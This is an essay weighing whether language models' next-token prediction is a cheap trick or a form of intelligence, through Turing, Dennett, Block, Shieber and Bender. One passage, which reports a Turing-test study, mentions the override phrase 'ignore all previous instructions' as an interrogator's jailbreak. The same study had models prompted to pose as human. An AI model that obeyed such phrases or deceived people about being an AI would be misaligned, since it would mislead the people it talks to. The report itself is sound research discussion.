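# Is Next-Token Prediction on Web Text a Cheap Trick or a Form of Intelligence?

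## What did the quick-probe assumption rule out, and why do language models put it in doubt?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing, much of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to talk about almost any subject. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the models rely on a cheap trick, meaning a method that produces intelligent-looking answers on a prepared range of inputs without the abilities those answers normally indicate. Others think nothing could predict such a wide range of human writing without modelling the world that writing describes, and that this is a form of intelligence.

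The disagreement predates the models. In 1985 the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that open-ended conversation is a good test of thinking, because no trick could get a machine through it.

### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and must say which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator. The interrogator may ask any question that can be put into words. French (2000) recounts in *The Turing Test* that Turing started from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and then put a machine in the man's place; most later versions drop the pretence about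 sex. French also stresses that failure proves nothing, since plenty of people would fail in the machine's role, so only a win is supposed to count as evidence.

Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making a correct identification after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes this prediction from the test itself, whose length and pass mark anyone can adjust. By the turn of the century, no program had come close to even the level he predicted. At the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, fairly unsubtle questions exposed the entrants. The contest ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). A few programs made headlines, including Eugene Goostman, which fooled a third of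 its judges in 2014, but the trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

### Dennett's assumption and its two claims

A conversation is a small sample of behaviour, so it may not tell us much about the rest. The philosopher Keith Gunderson raised this doubt in 1964. According to French's summary, Gunderson argued that a machine that wins the imitation game shows one skill, playing that game, whereas thinking covers all-purpose abilities. A decade later, the philosopher Stevenson replied that the game itself would require "a very large range of other properties".

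Daniel Dennett gave this answer its best-known form in *Can Machines Think?* (2004), an essay that first appeared in 1985. He thought people underestimate the test by orders of magnitude. Turing had taken for granted that nothing could win the game "without being able to perform indefinitely many other clearly intelligent actions" (quoted in Morris, *Words, Words, Words*), and Dennett named this the quick-probe assumption.

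Dennett explained the idea with a mock test for great cities, which Firschein (1986) recommends in *Turing Tests*, a post to an early AI mailing list. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. The test works because a city with all four will almost certainly have a thousand other things too, even though these four don't make a city great. A small town that knew the list could cheat by renting a painting and hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and passing would then be no evidence of what else the town had.

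Nobody can cheat in that way at the imitation game, because the interrogator makes up the questions during the conversation. Suppose there are only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn. After two turns there are a million possible sequences of questions, and after ten there are 10<sup>30</sup>. This combinatorial explosion makes it impossible to write all the replies beforehand, so the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a stored table, could exist only in theory. Even a single sentence can be hard to interpret. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence". Here "they" means the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", it means the committee. Grammar is not enough to tell which is meant, so a reader has to know something about committees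 and parades.

The assumption contains two claims that are worth keeping apart:

- **The breadth claim:** whatever wins the imitation game can also do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things.
- **The no-trick claim:** the breadth claim holds because no method gets a machine through open-ended conversation without the abilities that such conversation normally indicates.

In 1985 there was little reason to separate the breadth claim from the no-trick claim, since every known trick failed as soon as the questions strayed off topic. But a machine could support the breadth claim and still be evidence against the no-trick claim. Suppose a program converses well on every subject, writes working code, drafts contracts, explains jokes and does the many other things Dennett expected of a winner. If it does them all by one method that involves no understanding, Dennett's prediction was right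 but his reason for it was wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers raised roughly this possibility in 2020, when he speculated that the language model GPT-3 "suggests a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). However, the breadth claim is about intelligent actions, and someone who thinks an action is intelligent only if intelligence produced it will say that such a program counts against the breadth claim too, however well it performs.

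Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares two attitudes to whether the hidden method matters. Some philosophers think of intelligence as like a bad cold, which has a hidden cause and whose symptoms a child who wants to stay at home can fake. Others think of it as like fluency in Italian, since nobody can speak perfect Italian for an hour without being fluent. Shieber places Dennett in the second group because Dennett judged the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". Calling a machine's performance a trick assumes that intelligence is like the cold. But even people who care only about performance have grounds to object, because Dennett's wording includes a prediction about actions beyond the conversation, and a machine might fail at those.

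Morris rejects the assumption on different grounds. Claude can describe a sunset over a beach in detail, including the smell of the seaweed, although it has no eyes or nose. Morris concludes that fluent language is not even a reliable quick probe for sensory experience. The example is a good argument against inferring experience from description. It does not count against Dennett's assumption, which concerns further intelligent actions, and a blind novelist could write the same passage from reading alone.

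### How a language model produces a reply

*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes what a language model does, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete". The program cuts text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. In next-token prediction, a neural network (a formula with billions of adjustable numbers) uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

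Training needs a score for the predictions, and the standard one is the cross-entropy loss. Take the three-word text "dogs chase cats" and treat each word as one token. At each position the score looks only at the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and takes the negative logarithm of it:

| Word that came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
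| dogs | 1/64 | 6 |
| chase (after "dogs") | 1/8 | 3 |
| cats (after "dogs chase") | 1/2 | 1 |

The average over the three words is 10/3, or about 3.3 bits. For a text of *N* tokens the formula is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to token *w<sub>i</sub>* after seeing all the tokens before it. (Engineers usually take natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) The three probabilities multiply to 1/1024, the model's probability for the whole sentence, and 1024 is 2<sup>10</sup>, so a lower loss just means a higher probability for what people really wrote.

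The loss also penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose that after "dogs chase" people write "cats" half the time, and "cars" and "squirrels" a quarter of the time each. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.5 bits at this position, and no model can do better. A model that puts 98 per cent on "cats" and 1 per cent on each of the others averages more than 3 bits. To get a low loss, a model has to match how people continue the text in every context that the training text contains.

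In pre-training, the first and longest stage, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the loss, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process on more text. This produces a base model, which continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples of good replies, on people's preferences between pairs of replies, or on rewards for answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

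No one writes rules for any topic at either stage. This is a problem for Dennett's argument, which assumed that a trickster must prepare for the interrogator's questions one by one and can never finish. Pre-training prepares a model for practically all topics at once, by a single procedure, because people have already written about practically all of them. The finished model then computes a continuation for messages that nobody has typed before, rather than looking up its replies in a list, and Dennett thought a trick could not do that.

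### Language models in the imitation game

Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, report the most careful run of the original game with language models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and then, as a replication, 158 workers from Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on a few hand-written rules.

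GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two prompts (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). The plain prompt contained the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The persona prompt added an instruction to play a nerdy, introverted nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture, mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much. The table gives the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50 per cent.

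| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators in both groups judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than the real person, by a statistically significant margin. LLaMa did as well only among the Prolific workers, and among the students its rate did not differ significantly from chance. Without the persona, both models fell significantly below chance among the students. In a simpler, earlier experiment reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, interrogators talked to one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 6 to 50 per cent of games, depending on the prompt, and real people in 66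 per cent. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party experiments with older models, in which interrogators identified the machine more than nine times in ten.

Turing's forecast allowed interrogators to be right 70 per cent of the time, so a machine needs a win rate of only 30 per cent to fulfil it. Even ELIZA came within three points of that among the Prolific workers. Overall, it also did slightly better than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can translate and write programs and ELIZA cannot. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. At least in this range, then, the win rate is a poor guide to what else a machine can do.

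The conversations help explain why. The median game ran to eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdict. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, but few did. Dennett's argument depends on interrogators using their freedom to ask anything, and most of these did not. The persona also made the machine's task easier, because short answers and gaps in knowledge are unsurprising from a bored teenager.

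Jones and Bergen consider whether superficial tricks could explain the machine's success. They grant that style helped, but argue that tricks alone could not have been enough, because every game set the machine against a real person and it had to seem more human than that person to win. This argument is less convincing if interrogators judge by style, since a machine with a well-chosen style can then beat a real person who happens to type stiffly. Their more modest conclusion, that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence, fits the data better.

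People still dispute whether the result counts as a pass. *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025), a blog post, describes an article in *Nature* claiming that language models have killed the test, and objects to discarding Turing's idea along with it. Rapaport denies that there is a single Turing test. He says there are many tests of this kind, and that it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many of them before many judges. Drawing on Dennett's late work, he distinguishes "friendly conversation" with an ordinary person from "aggressive probing" by an expert, and says language models pass in the first setting and fail in the second. Dennett had warned against weak versions early on. In Firschein's summary, his 1985 essay concludes that the unrestricted test is strong enough if people use it well, and that weakened versions are everywhere. Five minutes of small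 talk looks like a weakened version. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, later compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns delicate judgments into indisputable results, but the test has not yet done that for language models.

The quick-probe assumption would be in doubt even without Jones and Bergen's experiment. An expert who can tell within minutes that she is talking to a language model, perhaps because it knows too much, can still discuss tax law, knitting and the parade permit with it and get sensible replies. Recognizing that it is a machine does not explain how it produces those replies.

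### The trick argument

The case against Dennett can be set out in six steps:

1. A language model writes its replies by next-token prediction, which it learned from human text on nearly every topic.
2. Regularities of wording in that text are enough for such prediction, without the abilities that the same replies would indicate in a person. **(The reply denies this premise.)**
3. A method that yields intelligent-looking replies over the range its training text prepared it for, without those abilities, is a cheap trick.
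4. So a language model converses by means of a cheap trick.
5. Language models hold open-ended conversations, on whatever topic the other party picks.
6. So a cheap trick can carry an open-ended conversation. The no-trick claim is false, and success in the imitation game is no longer good evidence of intelligence.

Some of Dennett's defenders may prefer to dispute step 5 because no model has yet survived determined questioning by experts, but this would save the no-trick claim only until one does. Step 1 is also somewhat too simple, because post-training helps shape the replies. The main reply is instead that step 2 is false, because a network has to model the world that human text describes in order to predict that text across so many topics.

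## What would make a method a cheap trick?

The clearest example of a cheap trick is an imaginary machine that Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. Its programmers consider every message a judge could type, then every message the judge could type next, and so on through an hour of conversation. At each point they write down one sensible answer, the one that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would give. During the test, the machine only looks up the conversation so far and types the stored answer.

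This machine would pass any test of up to an hour. Block still judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", in a passage that McDermott (2013) quotes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, because whatever intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two pioneers of computer science, had sketched the same idea in 1956, as Shieber (2006) notes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*

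Block defended what he called psychologism, the general doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could give the same replies in every actual and possible conversation, but only one of them be intelligent. If so, conversation alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but finds the evidence in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

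### How large and how strange the table is

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, calculated how big the lookup table would have to be. He first limits the judge to 500 characters per message, which allows about 7 × 10<sup>988</sup> messages on a 95-character keyboard, nearly all of them gibberish. So he restricts the judge further, to at most 85 words, mostly from a list of the 10,000 most common, with a little room for names and punctuation. That leaves roughly 3 × 10<sup>367</sup> messages, and the table needs an entry for each one to get through the first turn. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths, the tiny volumes below which current physics no longer works. For an hour with fifty exchanges, McDermott puts the total at about 10<sup>17,500</sup> entries, though his own figures multiply out to about 10<sup>18,350</sup>.

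If a judge types "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later, an ordinary program saves the name and retrieves it. Block's machine can't save anything, so its table needs a full set of later conversations for Pradeep, another for Michio and another for every other name, although these sets may differ in only a single word. The table also needs a stored delay for every character the machine types, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if the machine didn't.

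McDermott also thinks that if actors wrote the answers in such a table, the machine would only be passing on their intelligence. If an actor answers the judge live, the judge is obviously not talking to a machine. The same is true if many actors each prepare for one possible message and the judge hears from whichever actor prepared for the message sent. Preparing further ahead doesn't seem to change this.

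But a table could also come from a program. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she would. Only finitely many things can happen to it in an hour, so a mechanical procedure, similar to those software engineers use to speed up programs, could replace its reasoning bit by bit with stored results. Eventually, only a list of rules of the form "if the judge has typed this, answer that" would remain. The program would give the same replies at every stage. McDermott finds no step at which it would stop being intelligent, and concludes that we can't rule out that the table is intelligent too.

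That is hard to accept, because many small changes can together remove something that no single change removes, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. But the argument does make it clearer that a table only stores sensible replies, and somebody or something has to do the work of finding them. People who call the table stupid are usually thinking of the lookup, which takes no intelligence.

The most common objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that this objection is entirely about the resources the machine would need. He allows a conversation of up to 10<sup>20</sup> bits, far more than people ever exchange before deciding that they are talking to someone with a mind. A table covering all such conversations is finite, so computability theory doesn't rule out a computer that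 uses it in principle. But the table would be enormous, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Some defenders of the Turing test argue that a compact, efficient program couldn't hold a conversation unless it contained abstract concepts and an ability to learn and reason, since nothing else would explain how it used so little storage. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it would mean that two machines could behave identically and one could lack a mind simply because it was exponentially large.

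### What repeated conversations can prove

Shieber turned the point about storage into something close to a proof. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, but he counts a machine as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's machine fails this condition. A judge sees only a few conversations and cannot look at the machine's memory, so Shieber has to show that the judge can infer both the general capacity and the compact storage from the conversations alone.

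For the general capacity, Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner asks randomly chosen questions and the chance that a bluffer gets them all right shrinks with every round. He compares it to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, at least half of the board is very likely red.

Suppose a machine counts as having the general capacity if it replies sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. Judges hold *k* conversations, chosen at random, and pass the machine if it does well in more than three quarters of them. A machine without the capacity should fail in at least *k*/2 conversations on average. To pass, it has to fail in fewer than *k*/4, which is less than half the expected number. The Chernoff bound, a standard result about how far random samples stray from their average, limits the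 chance of this:

$$P(\text{false pass}) < e^{-\mu\delta^2/2} = e^{-k/16}$$

Here *μ* = *k*/2 is the expected number of failures, and *δ* = 1/2 is the fraction by which the actual number would have to fall short of *μ*. The table compares the formula's results with the figures Shieber printed.

| Conversations | Chance of a false pass, from the formula | Shieber's printed figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 1 in 518 | 1 in 500 |
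| 300 | below 1 in 139 million | 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 1,000 | below 1 in 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> |

The printed figure for 300 conversations doesn't follow from the formula. Shieber says that if as many people as are alive took the test, we should expect no false passes at the printed rate, but by the formula the expected number could be as high as fifty or sixty. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10<sup>10</sup> takes about 370 conversations. The discrepancy doesn't damage the argument, because the bound is very loose. For a machine that replies sensibly in exactly half of all conversations, the exact probability of passing with 300 conversations is below 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>.

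We can detect memorization by the same reasoning. A machine needs little storage to memorize only the conversations that the judges happen to hold. But if the judges choose them at random, the machine must also be ready for a large share of all other possible conversations, and their number doubles with each extra bit of length. A store of *S* bits can therefore cover conversations of at most about log<sub>2</sub> *S* bits, even if each stored reply takes only one bit.

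Shieber makes the store as large as physics could conceivably allow. He puts one bit in every Planck-sized volume of the universe, gets about 10<sup>184</sup> bits, and rounds this up to 10<sup>200</sup>. The base-2 logarithm of 10<sup>200</sup> is 664, which he rounds to 670. English text carries only about one bit of information per character, or about five bits per word, since most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. So a memorizing machine as big as the universe would run out of replies after roughly 140 words, less than a minute of talk. Even with 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, it would run out after about 800 words.

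Shieber (2014) argues in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* that the machine would in fact do worse, because it has to fetch its replies and no signal travels faster than light. A store the size of the universe would take billions of years to consult. The largest store that could answer in time would last about 27 seconds in a Turing test, and one with a radius of a mile and a more realistic storage density would last under six seconds.

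### Nine words

The storage calculation can be repeated for LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the language models Jones and Bergen tested. It has about 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or 0.8 terabytes. The base-2 logarithm of the number of bits is about 43. If the whole model were a lookup table, it would run out of replies after about 43 characters, or some nine words. Doubling the model's size would add one more character.

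Language models can carry on a conversation for more than nine words, so they don't work by pure lookup. They may well have memorized many passages, but they cannot have stored a separate reply for every conversation.

However, a machine doesn't have to be intelligent to avoid storing a huge table. A single rule that recognizes "My name is" and later repeats the next word will cover every name, with almost no storage. Such a rule is a heuristic. It gives the right answer on a limited class of inputs without representing why the answer is right. Block himself suggested that a machine might do as well in the test as most people by combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's.

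McDermott rejected this suggestion. He argued that nobody could shrink the table substantially without tackling the hard problems of AI, such as how to represent knowledge, how grammar and meaning interact, and how people move from one topic to another. He put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed otherwise, which was reasonable in 2013. Since then, engineers have built a machine that converses on nearly every topic and fits in less than a terabyte, without first working out explicit answers to those problems. Either the machine acquired some kind of answer to them in training, or a very large collection of heuristics can converse this broadly without one.

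Shieber's proof cannot separate these two possibilities, because both kinds of machine would be compact. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument against the Turing test, and says that some other argument might still succeed.

### Questions from the same source as the training text

The part of the proof about general capacity also has a weak point, because its formula holds only if the judges choose their conversations uniformly and independently from the whole space of possible conversations, and no judge does that. As McDermott noted, most strings of characters are gibberish, so "the whole space" has to mean something like all sensible conversations.

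Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, counts every string of a hundred words from a vocabulary of 10,000 and gets 10<sup>400</sup>. Shieber's rate of five bits per word gives about 10<sup>150</sup>, because it covers only text that English speakers are at all likely to write. In practice, judges' questions depend on what they have read, heard and talked about, and a web-trained model has learned from the same kind of text.

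This can go wrong when the judges' questions don't represent the full range of sensible questions. Suppose 95 per cent of the questions judges think of resemble something on the web, but only 40 per cent of all sensible questions do. A model that handles all the questions resembling something on the web, and no others, will almost certainly pass, however many conversations the judges hold. Yet it lacks the general capacity as Shieber defines it. Holding more conversations just makes the judges more confident in a mistake, because they keep asking mostly questions the model can handle.

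Shieber describes a related problem, the "cooked demo", in which a judge sticks to a line of conversation that she knows the program can handle. The transcript looks impressive to outsiders but proves nothing about the program's general abilities. With a web-trained model, an honest judge may produce much the same effect by accident.

One reply is that judges don't have to ask typical questions. Shieber points out that they can base each new question on the earlier answers, which could in theory make errors much rarer than his formula implies. A determined judge can look for failures by inventing a new game or changing a familiar puzzle. But few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators tried this, and it is hard to know which questions are unlike everything on the web.

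People also do best with the kinds of question they are used to, and nobody calls their conversation a trick for that reason. The sampling objection reduces what passing a test can prove, but it gives no reason to think that a web-trained model will fail on unusual questions. Testing the model on such questions would show whether it does.

### Levesque's cheap tricks

The computer scientist Hector Levesque worried about much smaller tricks than Block's. In a lecture published in 2014, he asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Most people have never considered this, but they can picture a crocodile's short legs and the high hedges, and they answer no. A program could also answer correctly by using the rule that anything not mentioned in its data doesn't happen. Levesque called this a cheap trick because it gives the right answer for a dubious reason, and the same rule would give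 the wrong answer if the question were about a gazelle.

In 2011 he had proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test he hoped would defeat such tricks. Its questions are pairs of sentences like the one about the parade permit, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. Schema writers try to avoid sentences that word statistics can settle. "The nurses threw out the pills because they were mouldy" would be a bad choice, because people write about mouldy pills more often than mouldy nurses. In the parade example, both the committee and the group could fear or advocate violence, so a reader needs to know why committees refuse permits. Isaak and Michael report in *Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences* that Levesque thought anything able to answer a series of these questions is probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve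 for people".

Guessing gets half the answers right on the Winograd schema challenge. According to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promotes the challenge, the organizers held the competition in 2016 and offered it again in 2018, with a $25,000 prize that the sponsor later withdrew. Nobody won it. Language models then improved. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that BERT, a Google model that learns to fill in missing words, scored 72.5 per cent after extra training on similar pronoun problems, up from the previous best of 63.7 per cent. By the end of 2019, other models of this general kind had passed 90 per cent.

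Systems that learned from large bodies of text beat the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was close to the opposite of what the organizers wanted. Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, hoped the contest would help researchers see the limits of such learning and send them back to the foundations of commonsense reasoning.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, asked whether the rising scores meant real progress towards common sense, and designed new checks on earlier experiments. The models may have learned what committees are like, or the schemas may have contained statistical clues that their writers missed. The scores alone are compatible with both explanations. A critic needs to say beforehand what would count as a trick, because if he decides every time a machine passes a test that the test must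 have allowed one, he will never discover that he is wrong.

### Criteria for a trick

The examples so far suggest four separate criteria. The table applies them to Block's machine, the crocodile rule, ordinary long multiplication, and a six-line program that Shieber describes. The program takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, so the judges unknowingly talk to each other.

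| Method | Cost grows with each new case | Fails outside a prepared range | Borrows its answers | Lacks structure matching the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | Yes | Yes, after an hour | Yes, from its programmers | Yes |
| Shieber's relay program | No | Yes, with only one judge | Yes, from the judges | Yes |
| "Never heard of it, so no" | No | Yes, with gazelles | No | Yes |
| Long multiplication | No | No | No | No |

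**Growth in description length.** According to Choi, a system memorizes if its description gets longer as it covers more cases, and it knows if a description of fixed length gives correct outputs over an unlimited range. A multiplication table needs a new entry for every pair of numbers, while the method of long multiplication fits on a page and works for any pair. The outputs must be correct because a program that repeats whatever the user types also has a short description and unlimited outputs.

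The criterion is too strict in some cases. A circuit that adds 128-bit numbers needs about twice as many parts as one that adds 64-bit numbers, so Choi classifies such circuits as computing without knowing, even though their method of addition is sound. The criterion also works poorly for facts. Nobody can work out the capital of Mongolia from the capital of Peru, so knowing more capitals requires storing more of them.

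**Failure outside the prepared range.** A trick works on the inputs its design or training prepared it for and fails on inputs that differ systematically from them, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. This is the only one of the four criteria that a judge can check just by asking questions. To apply it fairly, she has to know roughly what the preparation covered, and she should look at how the machine fails. A person facing an unfamiliar problem often solves part of it or notices that something is wrong, whereas the crocodile rule answers questions about gazelles just as readily as questions about crocodiles, even though it gets the gazelles wrong.

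**Borrowed answers.** Block compared his machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because an intelligent person is at the other end. He also described a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other. Borrowing in this sense has to mean more than learning from other people, since every educated person does that. In Block's examples, someone else has worked out the answer to the very question the judge asks. Some critics say that language models borrow intelligence more loosely from the people who wrote their training text, by recombining what those people wrote in answer to other questions. Showing that this is also a trick requires a further argument.

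**No structure matching the subject matter.** The steps of long multiplication, such as carrying a ten into the next column, correspond to facts about numbers. A program that understood the parade sentence would presumably contain representations of the committee, the group, and what each of them wants. Block's machine contains only strings of text and the strings that follow them. Psychologism therefore means that researchers have to look inside a system to check for matching structure. The system must also use that structure to produce its answers, since a chess program could contain a perfect map of the board that plays no part in choosing its moves.

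## Why do critics say that a web-trained predictor is such a trick?

Critics of language models make several complaints, and answering one often leaves the others unanswered. Some deny that a model's words mean anything. Some accept that its answers are good but credit the people who wrote its training text, or compare the model to a photocopier that blurs what it copies. Four scholars proposed in 2025 that people stop asking whether the model thinks.

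### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagined two English speakers living alone on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

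The octopus handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only a couple of sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says the octopus fails when a good reply requires connecting words to circumstances it cannot observe.

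Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually something outside language. Training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that no system can learn meaning from text alone, no matter how much text it is trained on.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. As Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reconstruct the argument in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a model's training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener, so its text expresses no intention to communicate, and readers supply whatever meaning they find in it.

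Bender and Koller use the octopus story to support a claim about meaning and to predict that the octopus will get caught. The prediction has held up poorly. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies, but a current chatbot gives sensible advice. The octopus had overheard only two people, who had never discussed bears, whereas the web contains a great deal of writing by people who have met them. A fair test of a language model has to rely on a fact about the world that people rarely write down.

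Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe such a case. Psychologists use a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" to test whether children understand false beliefs. Someone who finds the closed bag will expect chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognize that the person would know it held popcorn. Pi and colleagues later removed many of these errors by spelling out what such details imply, for instance that people can see into a transparent bag. Bender and Koller would expect the original mistake from a system that has never seen a bag. The improvement is harder for them to explain, since it came from adding more words, though a critic can say that those words only made the right continuation easier to guess.

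The best-known reply to the claim about meaning is *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), by the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill. They argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. People can't see or touch the equator, for example, so they learn the word from its relations to words such as "pole", "hemisphere" and "latitude", and anyone who can use all of these correctly understands it. A model's concepts could be related in the same way. Piantadosi and Hill add that researchers can find out whether they are only by examining how the model's internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or training objective.

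The standard objection is that knowing how words relate to each other isn't enough if none of them connects to anything besides other words. Someone who knows no Chinese could study a Chinese dictionary forever and learn only which symbols go with which. This is convincing for a person who has only a dictionary, but less clearly so for much richer text, in which people describe what they saw, did and expected. The objection in its original form also doesn't apply to the many current models that process images and sound as well as text.

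Yildirim and Paul, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, take a position in between. They credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but deny them a grounded understanding of concepts. Such knowledge would be enough for Dennett's prediction about further intelligent actions. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, as Bender and Koller say, then no conversation could show that a model has it, and every text-trained model would be a trick, even one that never failed at anything.

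### Whose answers are they?

In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a reader discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor says that the people whose work the software aggregates are intelligent, but the software isn't. On this view, the software borrows intelligence more loosely than Block's machine does, but the objection challenges Dennett's inference more directly than the octopus example does.

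A person who can talk sensibly about any topic shows a flexible mind, because nobody lives long enough to prepare for every topic the way pre-training prepares a model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a related argument by the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, not intelligence, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. On this view, the generality is in the data, and the model passes on what millions of authors, each knowledgeable about a few things, have written.

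The model resembles Dennett's cheating town, if the town had rented every attraction a visitor could think of. Visitors would find little missing, but they would be wrong to conclude that the town could produce its own painters.

The usual reply is that people borrow knowledge too. A doctor learned nearly everything she knows from teachers and textbooks, but nobody credits her diagnoses to the textbooks. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) makes a similar point about memorization. It argues that critics seldom show how much a model relies on memory or explain why doing so should rule out cognition, and that people often use memory for tasks that look like reasoning.

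Still, a doctor can use what she has read to treat a patient whose combination of illnesses no textbook describes. The comparison with education supports the case for the model only if the model can do something similar with its reading. To find out whether it does more than pass on what people wrote, we have to test it on questions that no author has answered, and there are at least two kinds.

Sometimes an answer follows from what people have written, but nobody has worked it out. For example, two twelve-digit numbers picked at random have almost certainly never been multiplied together before. If a model gets their product right without a calculator, it did the multiplication itself rather than repeating an answer someone had written, even though it learned how to multiply from other people.

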